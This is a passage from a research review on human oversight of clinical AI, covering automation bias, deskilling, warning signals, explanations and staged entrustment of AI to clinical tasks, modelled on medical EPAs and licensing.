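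In a harder case, the missing fact is not in the records either. Atiku and colleagues give the example of discharging newborn babies from intensive care. Staff learn whether a baby is ready to go home by watching how it feeds and how the parents cope over days or weeks. In one of the Reddit threads that Atiku and colleagues studied, a parent described a physician who proposed removing a baby's feeding tube and nurses who successfully argued for waiting another day. In another, a rehabilitation clinician had received an AI-written discharge summary for a patient on an anticonvulsant. The summary listed the drug but did not explain the dose or mention whether the patient had ever had a seizure.

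Atiku and colleagues combine the two cases. Suppose an LLM drafts the baby's discharge summary from notes that record when the tube came out but not why the nurses wanted to wait. A doctor who compares the draft with the notes will find that they agree. To discover the omission, the doctor would have to suspect that something was missing and ask the nurses or the parents. The researchers call it "oversight asymmetry" when someone has a duty to check an output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly.

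The researchers did not observe any use of AI in neonatal discharge, so this is an argument about how review could fail. Some contributors to the threads were happy with AI summaries. Several valued a tool that linked each statement to the note it came from, and one clinician who always checked the summaries estimated that they at least halved the time the work took. Such links make it quicker to verify what a summary contains, but they help little with omissions, because a missing statement has no link.

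### Whether AI weakens the reviewer's own skill

A clinician who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task without it. This loss of skill, called deskilling, would weaken human review because clinicians who can no longer find a tumour themselves are unlikely to notice when the software misses one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

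Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then used the tool on some days and not on others. In the three months or so before the centres introduced the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

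The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. But much else changed at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from any effect of the AI.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. A change in patients could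 explain this, but so could deskilling that the AI only partly offset.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, because a centre with an unusually high rate over three months will tend to have a lower one afterwards, with or without AI. Rates fell by 8 and 12 points at the two centres where they were initially highest, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The consequences for patients are also unclear, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

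The closest later test found no deskilling. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only changes within each row of the table are comparable:

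| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary loss of attention could have worn off in the Norwegian group. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI. They may have taken little notice of it, which would give them little reason to lose skill through using it. Their results are compatible with no change or a fall of roughly five points. Among the inexperienced doctors, improvement from two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some deskilling.

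A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, is closer to the Polish situation because it looked at examinations done without AI in a period when AI was in use. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 matched patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had high detection rates improved. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, which gave the doctors time to improve for other reasons.

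AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, supported by one finding, but the later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced colonoscopists less likely. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI, as Budzyń and colleagues recommend. It would also need to measure how often doctors notice the AI's mistakes, which none of these studies did.

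### How the clinics compare with the experiments

The Kenyan clinicians left harmful advice out of their final notes in 42% of cases, which is within the wide range of catch rates from the experiments. The comparison is rough because some of the harmful advice repeated the clinicians' own mistakes, but it does not suggest that responsibility for real patients makes clinicians reliable at rejecting bad advice.

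Clinicians in the field also rejected good advice, apparently more often than participants in trials. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer 36% of the time. In the Kenyan safety study, the AI offered useful guidance on a risky plan in about 480 consultations, and clinicians kept to the plan in 362 of them, or roughly three-quarters. The tasks differ, and changing a decision takes more effort in a clinic. A trial participant selects another option, while a clinical officer may have to order a test, rewrite a prescription and explain the change to a patient who is ready to leave.

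The largest difference is in the effect on patients. Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the Lahore trial, and good advice raised them by 12 in the dermatology study, but the Kenyan trial detected neither harm nor benefit to patients. Bad advice was rare there, clinicians often ignored good advice, and treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups. A large change in the quality of decisions can therefore barely change how many patients recover within two weeks.

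Complaints about omissions were more common than complaints about invented information at both Californian hospitals, but the experiments barely tested omissions. A hospital that judged its note-writing software by the experiments' catch rates would therefore know little about how well its staff deal with omissions.

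## Experiments on making review work better

Clinicians may miss fewer errors if hospitals change the conditions in which they review. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they say a reviewer needs knowledge of how the system works, enough time to check its output, the authority to reject its advice, and the ability to intervene in practice.

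Most remedies that researchers have tested aim to improve clinicians' knowledge. Training teaches them how AI tends to fail, explanations give the reasons for a particular answer, and warning signals indicate how likely that answer is to be wrong. Cognitive forcing protects clinicians' own judgement from the AI's influence without giving them new information. It fits best under the category of time, which Yu (2026) restates as "cognitive space" in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*.

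Participants in the experiments have the authority and ability to intervene, because they can enter a different answer when they disagree with the AI. Hospital staff may not have that freedom. Atiku and colleagues found that people who recognised or reported a problem did not necessarily control the final decision. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, warns that a required signature records a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer could have stopped anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. Otherwise, they can't safely use their power to switch it off.

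### Warning signals from other AI systems

A hospital can help reviewers by marking the answers they should doubt. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team found in its first trial that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when given flawed advice. The team later tested this kind of marking in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

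The ratings came from three LLMs from different companies, listed in the trial's registered plan as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence in a recommendation was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the three flawed cases accounted for the whole gain, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. Errors lowered the average score by 14 points in the team's first trial, so the signals may have recovered about half of that loss, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

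The gain is an average over all six cases, so the physicians may have become better at distinguishing wrong advice from right, or just more suspicious of all advice. Suspicion helps when half the advice is wrong. But with an AI that errs in 3.4% of cases, as the tool in the African clinics did, wrongly overriding one more percentage point of the correct advice would cancel out the benefit of catching about 28 more points of the wrong advice. General suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the traffic light varied from case to case. But the benchmark figure did not vary, and the trial tested the two together, so it cannot separate their effects.

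With the signals, physicians also rely partly on three models to detect errors, because a red light alerts them to a problem they would otherwise have to notice unaided. This is sensible if the models recognise the adviser's errors, but they may make the same ones, since LLMs' errors resemble one another's more than they resemble physicians'. One of the three models had also given the advice. In the trial it was rating errors that researchers had inserted, and it would probably be worse at detecting its own.

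The signals could reduce the share of errors physicians catch if the raters make the same errors as the adviser. Suppose physicians catch 40% of errors without signals. With signals, they catch 60% of the errors flagged red but only 20% of the others, because the lack of a red light reassures them. If the raters flag 80% of errors, physicians catch 52% overall. If the raters share most of the adviser's errors and flag only 30%, physicians catch 32%. A hospital could test for this by running the raters on the adviser's known errors before showing clinicians any signals.

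### Comparing two separate opinions

Another remedy is to have the clinician and the AI each analyse the case and then compare their answers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 US physicians. It used the same six cases and scoring scheme as the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped. The researchers gave GPT-4 instructions for working with a physician. After GPT-4 and the physician had both assessed a case, GPT-4 summarised where they agreed and differed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The physician could then question GPT-4 before giving a final answer.

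The 27 physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. The 43 who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final score. This is a much better result than in Goh's trial, but physicians working with the AI still did not outscore the AI alone.

Physicians who consulted the AI before answering had total scores only three points higher than those who answered first (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would determine a patient's care. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the AI improved these decisions in 52 cases and worsened them in 12.

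Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well in Goh's trial. A simpler possible explanation is that participants had to paste the whole case into the system, so they all saw a full analysis, which many of Goh's physicians may never have seen. Participants were also more used to the technology. In their trial, 8% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in Goh's. The synthesis was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because it was optional for physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, and they did at least as well as the others.

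The order affected the AI too. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and GPT-4 did not fully ignore them even when told to. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the AI went first. This influence makes the AI's list a poor check on the physician's. Software could prevent it by completing the AI's analysis before the model receives the physician's answer.

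The trial planted no errors, so it provides little evidence about how often physicians catch AI errors. When the AI is as good as this one was, physicians do better if they follow it closely, so an order of work that encourages this will look better. The same order could be harmful with a weaker AI, or in the minority of cases where a strong one is wrong.

### Explanations

Official guidance relies heavily on explanations. They are central to the FDA's exemption for decision support, and Dennstädt and colleagues advise European hospitals to use "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias.

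In an early test of this idea, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced a prediction, and could have exposed the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease.

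The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. Even a gain of about seven points, the top of the confidence interval, would not have undone all the harm. A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the software's prediction, but the clinician still has to work out whether that makes sense.

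LLMs can give their reasons in words, which ought to be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a scan and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument scored 12.2 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

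Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their own figures on wrong advice give little support to this:

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 30% |

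The ranges depend on whether the explanation was sound. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the step-by-step argument as with the diagnosis alone. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the argument was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests they were judging the diagnosis and paying less attention to the reasoning.

Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to argue step by step. The advantage over the bare diagnosis remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though they point out that this excludes cases where the advice may have mattered most.

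The clearest warning is about the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses not on it. Doctors routinely use such lists, and the system in Everett's trial also offered five.

Physicians in a larger experiment resisted wrong advice better, but not because of the explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) had 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public judge images of skin conditions with an AI's help. Participants saw either the AI's prediction and confidence level with no explanation, or a prediction supported by similar images, a heat map or an LLM's explanation (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

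The LLM's explanations made the public more dependent on the AI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the explanations lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. Wrong advice did not have this effect on physicians. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with LLM explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

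The difference in tasks may partly explain why the physicians were resilient while Qazi's first trial found large losses. Members of the public had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses and could add the AI's wrong suggestion without dropping the right one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, so experience probably matters too.

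Even the experienced physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with an LLM explanation. This is the best evidence here for cognitive forcing, which did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. It is less clear how much harm the deference did. The 2025 version by Xu and colleagues reports worse results when the AI was wrong, but the final abstract, reproduced by Stanford, says only that seeing the AI first may strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

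Some explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it didn't, and the gain did not depend on experience. But doctors can become more accurate overall by following good advice more often, even if they catch no more of the AI's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured trust, of which 24 reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed effects or none. A hospital that judged explanations by whether they increased doctors' trust in the software could easily mistake greater deference for better oversight.

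### What each remedy costs

The remedies differ greatly in how much clinicians' time they use:

| Remedy | Effect on reviewers | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Unknown for catching errors | 10 to 20 hours, once | Both of Qazi's trials trained everyone, so neither measured its effect |
| Cognitive forcing | Less deference in one experiment, no benefit in two | About 1 to 1.5 minutes a case | Three experiments with different tasks |
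| Explanations | From no clear gain to about 7 points over the bare answer | About half a minute's extra reading | Several experiments, with conflicting results |
| Warning signals with a confidence rating | 7.6 points | Probably seconds | One trial of 72 physicians |
| Protected time | Unknown | As much as the hospital allows | No experiment here varied it |

The time for cognitive forcing comes from Everett's trial, where physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. The reading time is an estimate based on word counts from Spitzer's experiment, where GPT-4's advice averaged 189 words with a step-by-step argument and 63 without one.

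If training works, it takes little time per patient, since twenty hours spread over 5,000 patients comes to about 14 seconds each. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from an LLM when they also have training in AI. That is a good reason to train them, but a doctor who learns to get more from correct advice may be no better at spotting wrong advice.

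Longer reviews also may not help. Physicians in Qazi's first trial had 12.5 minutes for each case and no patient waiting, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Rushed clinicians might do even worse, as Price argues, but measuring the difference would require an experiment that gave some reviewers less time than others.

When a remedy slows every case, the time needed to catch each additional error increases as errors become rarer. Suppose one extra minute per case raises the share of errors caught by ten percentage points, and the AI errs in 3.4% of cases. Clinicians would then catch one more error for about every 294 cases they review, at nearly five extra hours of work. That time is well spent if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a clumsy phrase in a discharge note.

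Warning signals could make better use of the extra time. If they marked a tenth of cases and those contained half the errors, spending the extra minute only on marked cases would catch one more error for about every hour of work. The software could also hide its answer in those cases until the clinician had given their own, which would limit cognitive forcing to the cases where it is most likely to help. The experiments tested these remedies separately, so their combined effect is a guess. The signals would still miss errors that the raters shared with the AI, so the hospital would have to check some unmarked cases at random to find them.

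## A proposal from medical education: entrusting AI with tasks in stages

All the remedies in the previous section keep a clinician checking the AI's output. Hospitals have long used a different arrangement for junior doctors, who are capable but still make mistakes. They let junior doctors do a little at first under a senior colleague's supervision, then give them more independence one task at a time as they prove themselves. Since late 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed a similar approach for AI, in which human review would start out strict and then shrink or end for each task the AI had shown it could do.

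### How supervisors come to trust a trainee

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) describes a doctor supervising a medical student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor could sit in, or let the student see the patient alone and judge from the student's report whether it went well. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might prefer to stay in the room because a mistake could do more harm, even though the student is just as able.

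Supervisors make such decisions every day, often without spelling them out. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced the entrustable professional activity (EPA) to define more clearly what these decisions are about. An EPA is a unit of clinical work that a supervisor can hand to someone who has shown they are competent to do it. In *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*, van Lieshout, Malzkorn and colleagues (2022) drew up seven EPAs for surgeons who operate on the brain's blood vessels, including bypass surgery and operations on simple aneurysms. They rejected "professional development" because it is not a unit of work.

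The most common scale has five levels of entrustment:

1. The trainee observes and does not act.
2. The trainee acts under the direct supervision of someone ready to step in.
3. The trainee acts alone, with a supervisor who comes quickly if called.
4. The trainee works alone, and a supervisor reviews the work from a distance or afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

Some programmes divide the levels further so that supervision can decrease gradually. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a Taiwanese scheme for radiation technologists in which, at level 3, a supervisor first checks every item of the trainee's work, then only the key items, and finally the key items only when needed.

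*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, a guide for medical educators, divides a full EPA description into eight sections. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* applies them to occupational therapy. The sections include the limits of the task, what could go wrong, the sources of evidence about the trainee, the level to reach by each stage of training, and an expiration date. The teachers who supply the evidence say how closely they would supervise the trainee if a similar task came up again.

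Committees then weigh the evidence. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* covers 15 US programmes where a committee assigned each trainee paediatrician levels for 17 EPAs twice a year. Trainees can also lose autonomy. In Holzhausen and colleagues' model, the outcome of each decision influences the next, so a supervisor may watch even an experienced trainee more closely after something has gone wrong.

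The system is less exact than it may seem. van Lieshout and colleagues note that nobody has set a threshold of measured performance for their EPAs. Holzhausen and colleagues point out that a supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee only because no one else is around. They also distinguish "grounded" trust, which takes long contact with the trainee, from trust based on credentials alone or on a first impression.

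### Rating software on a trainee's scale

In March 2025, *Academic Medicine* published *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including Ten Cate, propose rating AI in this way. They would judge an AI tool on one task at a time, by three qualities that supervisors also look for in trainees: ability (competence to do the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). These judgments would help decide how large a role to give the tool, on an entrustment scale made for AI.

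Benevolence has a different meaning when applied to AI. In the psychological model that Holzhausen and colleagues use, a benevolent person wants to do good to the one who trusts them, apart from any wish for profit. A school cannot easily find out whether software wants anything, but it can test whether it treats groups of applicants differently. Gin and colleagues have a practical reason to keep the idea, since they fear that commercial motives will otherwise shape how AI enters medical training.

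They had educational tasks in mind, such as screening applications to medical school or appraising the feedback that teachers give. A mistake in these tasks may deny an applicant a place, but it does not give a patient the wrong drug. Later proposals also focused mainly on education. *SCALES-AI*, a rating scheme from emergency medicine, adds equity to the list of qualities and states that it is for educational, not clinical, use.

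*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) sets out levels from 0 to 5 that resemble ten Cate's. A higher number on ten Cate's trainee scale means less supervision, but here it means that an unreviewed error would do more damage, so oversight is stricter. Level 1 is clerical help such as formatting, and level 5 is advice on high-stakes matters, such as a summary for the committee that decides whether a learner progresses. Level 0 covers what AI should not do at all, including unreviewed grading. If a hospital adopted these numbers but read them as levels of independence, it would give its AI the most freedom on high-stakes tasks.

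### Staged autonomy and licences for clinical AI

Clinicians sometimes suggest the same idea unprompted. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that an AI "works safely in our patients and in our hospital" before trusting it. The researchers call this attitude professional probation.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) turns probation into three levels for clinical work. At the lowest level, the AI compares the output of conventional rule-based software with the patient's record and flags discrepancies. At the middle level, it makes recommendations, which people review. At the highest, it may act by itself in narrowly defined uses, still under supervision. Each level is supposed to set what the system may do given the evidence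 so far. The top level requires "convincing confirmation" of safe and stable behaviour, so a hospital would still have to decide what it finds convincing.

Such a confirmation may apply only to a narrow range of uses. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) draw partly on EPAs to describe each use of clinical AI by eight features. Five concern the clinical work, including the patient's condition, the care setting and the task, and three concern the AI's role, including how much authority it has. These features can combine in billions of ways, and the researchers argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another. They cite analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance on outside data.

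That claim probably goes too far. The number of combinations does not show how much performance varies between them, and an AI that reads X-rays well in one ward may do equally well in the next. If every combination needed its own trial, validation would be impossible. But the radiology figures are a good reason to check whether performance carries over rather than assume it does.

Other researchers would make entrustment a legal status. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) ask whether AI should be licensed as doctors and nurse practitioners are. They were responding partly to a bill in the US Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off, which they think may still be a stretch. Under their scheme, summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an AI would take technical examinations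 and then go through a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, the equivalent of a junior doctor's residency. A licence would specify the AI's permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy. Each hospital would grant privileges within that licence and could withdraw them. A licensing board could put the AI on probation, require a patch, or suspend it, and would publish a list of disciplined models.

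Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman illustrated it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, with a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist examination. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it might receive a licence, expiring after a year or two, to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe.

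Emanuel also co-wrote the essay arguing that human correction will probably make a superior AI's results worse. That argument is compatible with the staged proposal if human review is a temporary test that ends when the AI passes. The examination is the weaker part of that test because passing examinations has not made models reliable in the clinic, as Safavi-Naini and colleagues observe. Most of the evidence that an AI is ready must therefore come from the supervised period.

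It is also unclear what would hold the licence. In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, an account of the Bressman proposal by CHLPI, Harvard's health law centre, the developer gets a licence for the base model. Bergman, objecting to a different federal review scheme, argues that clinical risk arises where a model is deployed. A hospital can give the same model different instructions and connect it to different records, and it may then make different mistakes. Local privileges would catch some of these mistakes. An editorial published with the Bressman paper, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal a clever thought experiment and names two obstacles: defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

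### Trusting the AI and trusting the person who uses it

Medical educators also speak of entrustment when they decide whether to let a student or junior doctor use AI. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers this decision and the decision to trust the AI in one curriculum. Clinicians have to judge the AI's output much as they would a junior colleague's work, and teachers have to judge whether the trainee is competent to do that. The two judgments can differ. A careful student may be able to use a mediocre note-writing tool safely, but even an accurate one is unsafe if the student signs every draft without checking it.

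*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, focuses on trainees and describes two risks besides deskilling. "Never-skilling" means that a learner never acquires a skill because the AI always did the work, and "mis-skilling" means that a learner learns the AI's errors as correct practice. The review cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from an LLM.

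Their remedy is a teaching conversation called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Suppose a student has used a chatbot to work out why a patient is short of breath. According to Ethical Psychology (2026), the supervisor asks for the student's own reasoning before the student reveals what the AI suggested. Guidance from AAAAI (2026), the US professional society for allergists, adds that the student should report which tool and prompts they used. The supervisor then asks what supports or contradicts the diagnosis and how the student verified the answer. The student reflects on what to improve, the supervisor teaches what was missing, and the conversation ends with a recommendation on how independently the student should use AI.

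Asking for the student's reasoning first resembles cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in experiments. It also helps the supervisor learn what the student knows, which the supervisor cannot tell from an AI-assisted answer alone. The obvious test of DEFT-AI would be whether learners taught this way catch more planted errors than other learners.

The method is demanding for the supervisor. Grover (2026), in *Who trains the trainers?*, calls it "double supervision", since the learner supervises the AI and the teacher supervises the learner's supervision. A senior doctor who has never used an AI agent must decide whether the AI's list of diagnoses is good, whether the learner changed it sensibly, and whether the learner could have written it unaided. Ethical Psychology presents the trainee's greater familiarity with the technology as a chance to learn together. That may help them find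 out how a tool behaves, but it does not help a teacher whose own diagnostic skill has faded. Grover cites a trial of AI-assisted programming in which people who had used AI scored 50% on a later skills quiz, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, with the largest gap in finding bugs.

Some educators would therefore make trainees qualify without AI first. *AI In Dental Education* argues that entrustable professional activities involving AI should be open only to students who have shown they can do the work alone. *From authoring to editing* treats reviewing AI-written notes as a clinical skill in its own right and has students look for errors and omissions in a draft note from a simulated consultation. Patil and colleagues note that practice without AI is getting harder to find because students now rotate through clinics where software writes the notes. A student who never writes one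 may never learn to turn a patient's story into an assessment and a plan.

A hospital that puts an AI on level 2 relies on the reviewing clinician, but rarely checks whether that clinician is qualified to review AI. It could treat review as an EPA and test clinicians with planted errors before letting them approve output alone. The trainees who rejected only 26% of GPT-4o's faulty examination answers would presumably have needed more practice first, and some senior clinicians might too.

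### An illustration: renewing blood-pressure prescriptions

Suppose a group of clinics wants software to renew prescriptions for lisinopril and amlodipine, two common blood-pressure drugs. The example is invented, including its thresholds and figures. The next section discusses real pilots of AI prescribing.

An EPA description would start with the limits of the task. The software may renew an existing prescription at the same dose for an adult whose blood pressure was on target within the past six months. Patients on lisinopril also need a blood test from the past year, because the drug can raise potassium and affect the kidneys. The software must refer the request to a pharmacist if the patient is pregnant, reports fainting or a swollen face, has started an interacting drug or wants a different dose. The description would also record the harm that mistakes could cause. Renewing lisinopril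 during pregnancy can harm the fetus, and wrongly refusing a renewal can leave a patient untreated.

| Level | What the software does | Evidence for promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Decides each request in the background, where nobody sees its answer | Independent assessors find no more harmful errors in its decisions than in the clinicians' | None, but the clinics can end the project |
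| 2. Act under direct supervision | Drafts each renewal for a pharmacist to approve | A blind check of a random sample confirms the low error rate on current requests | A draft that breaks a safety limit sends it to level 1 |
| 3. Act with help at hand | Renews requests within the limits and refers the rest to a pharmacist on duty | It refers every planted request that contains a danger sign | A missed danger sign sends it to level 2 |
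| 4. Act with later review | Renews as before, while pharmacists check a sample afterwards | None, but the clinics must reconfirm the level every year | A serious error, or a sudden change in how often it refers patients, sends it to level 2 |
| 5. Supervise others | The clinics do not grant this level | | |

Level 2 is the usual arrangement, with a human in the loop. The AI first operates autonomously at level 3, where the pharmacist is on the loop and can still stop a renewal before the patient collects the drug. The clinics could add the finer Taiwanese steps between these two levels, so that pharmacists first narrow their checks to the potassium result and possible pregnancy, and later stop routine checks.

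At Level 1, students observe in order to learn, while software is tested where it cannot hurt anyone. The clinicians' decisions may also be wrong, so assessors would review disagreements without knowing which decision was the software's. They would also need to review some agreements, in case the software and the clinicians make the same mistakes.

At level 3, a trainee has to know when to call for help, and the software similarly has to refer the right requests to the pharmacist. Counting referrals can't show whether it does, because software that refers 30% of requests may be referring the wrong 30%. The clinics therefore mix test requests containing danger signs with the real ones to check whether the software refers them.

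The clinics stop at level 4 because supervising involves more than spotting errors. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility* argues that AI cannot supervise clinicians because supervision requires contextual judgement, ethical responsibility and legal accountability. An AI can still check human work, as AI Consult did in Kenya, as long as a person makes the decision.

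When the vendor updates the software, its record describes an earlier version, unlike a doctor's record, which still describes the same person. Patil and colleagues warn that a model may get worse without notice after an update. Sending the software back to level 1 after each update would be safe but could make the scheme unworkable. For example, if levels 1 to 3 take six months in total and the vendor updates the software every four months, it never reaches level 4.

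The clinics could instead keep a file of past requests with agreed answers, including every request that an earlier version got wrong. They would run the new version on the file before using it for patients, and pharmacists would examine each decision that had changed. If none was dangerous, the software would run at level 3 for two weeks, with a limited number of renewals, and then return to level 4. Otherwise it would drop to level 2. The clinics would need to add new cases to the file from time to time, since a vendor may tune its product to pass a test it has seen.

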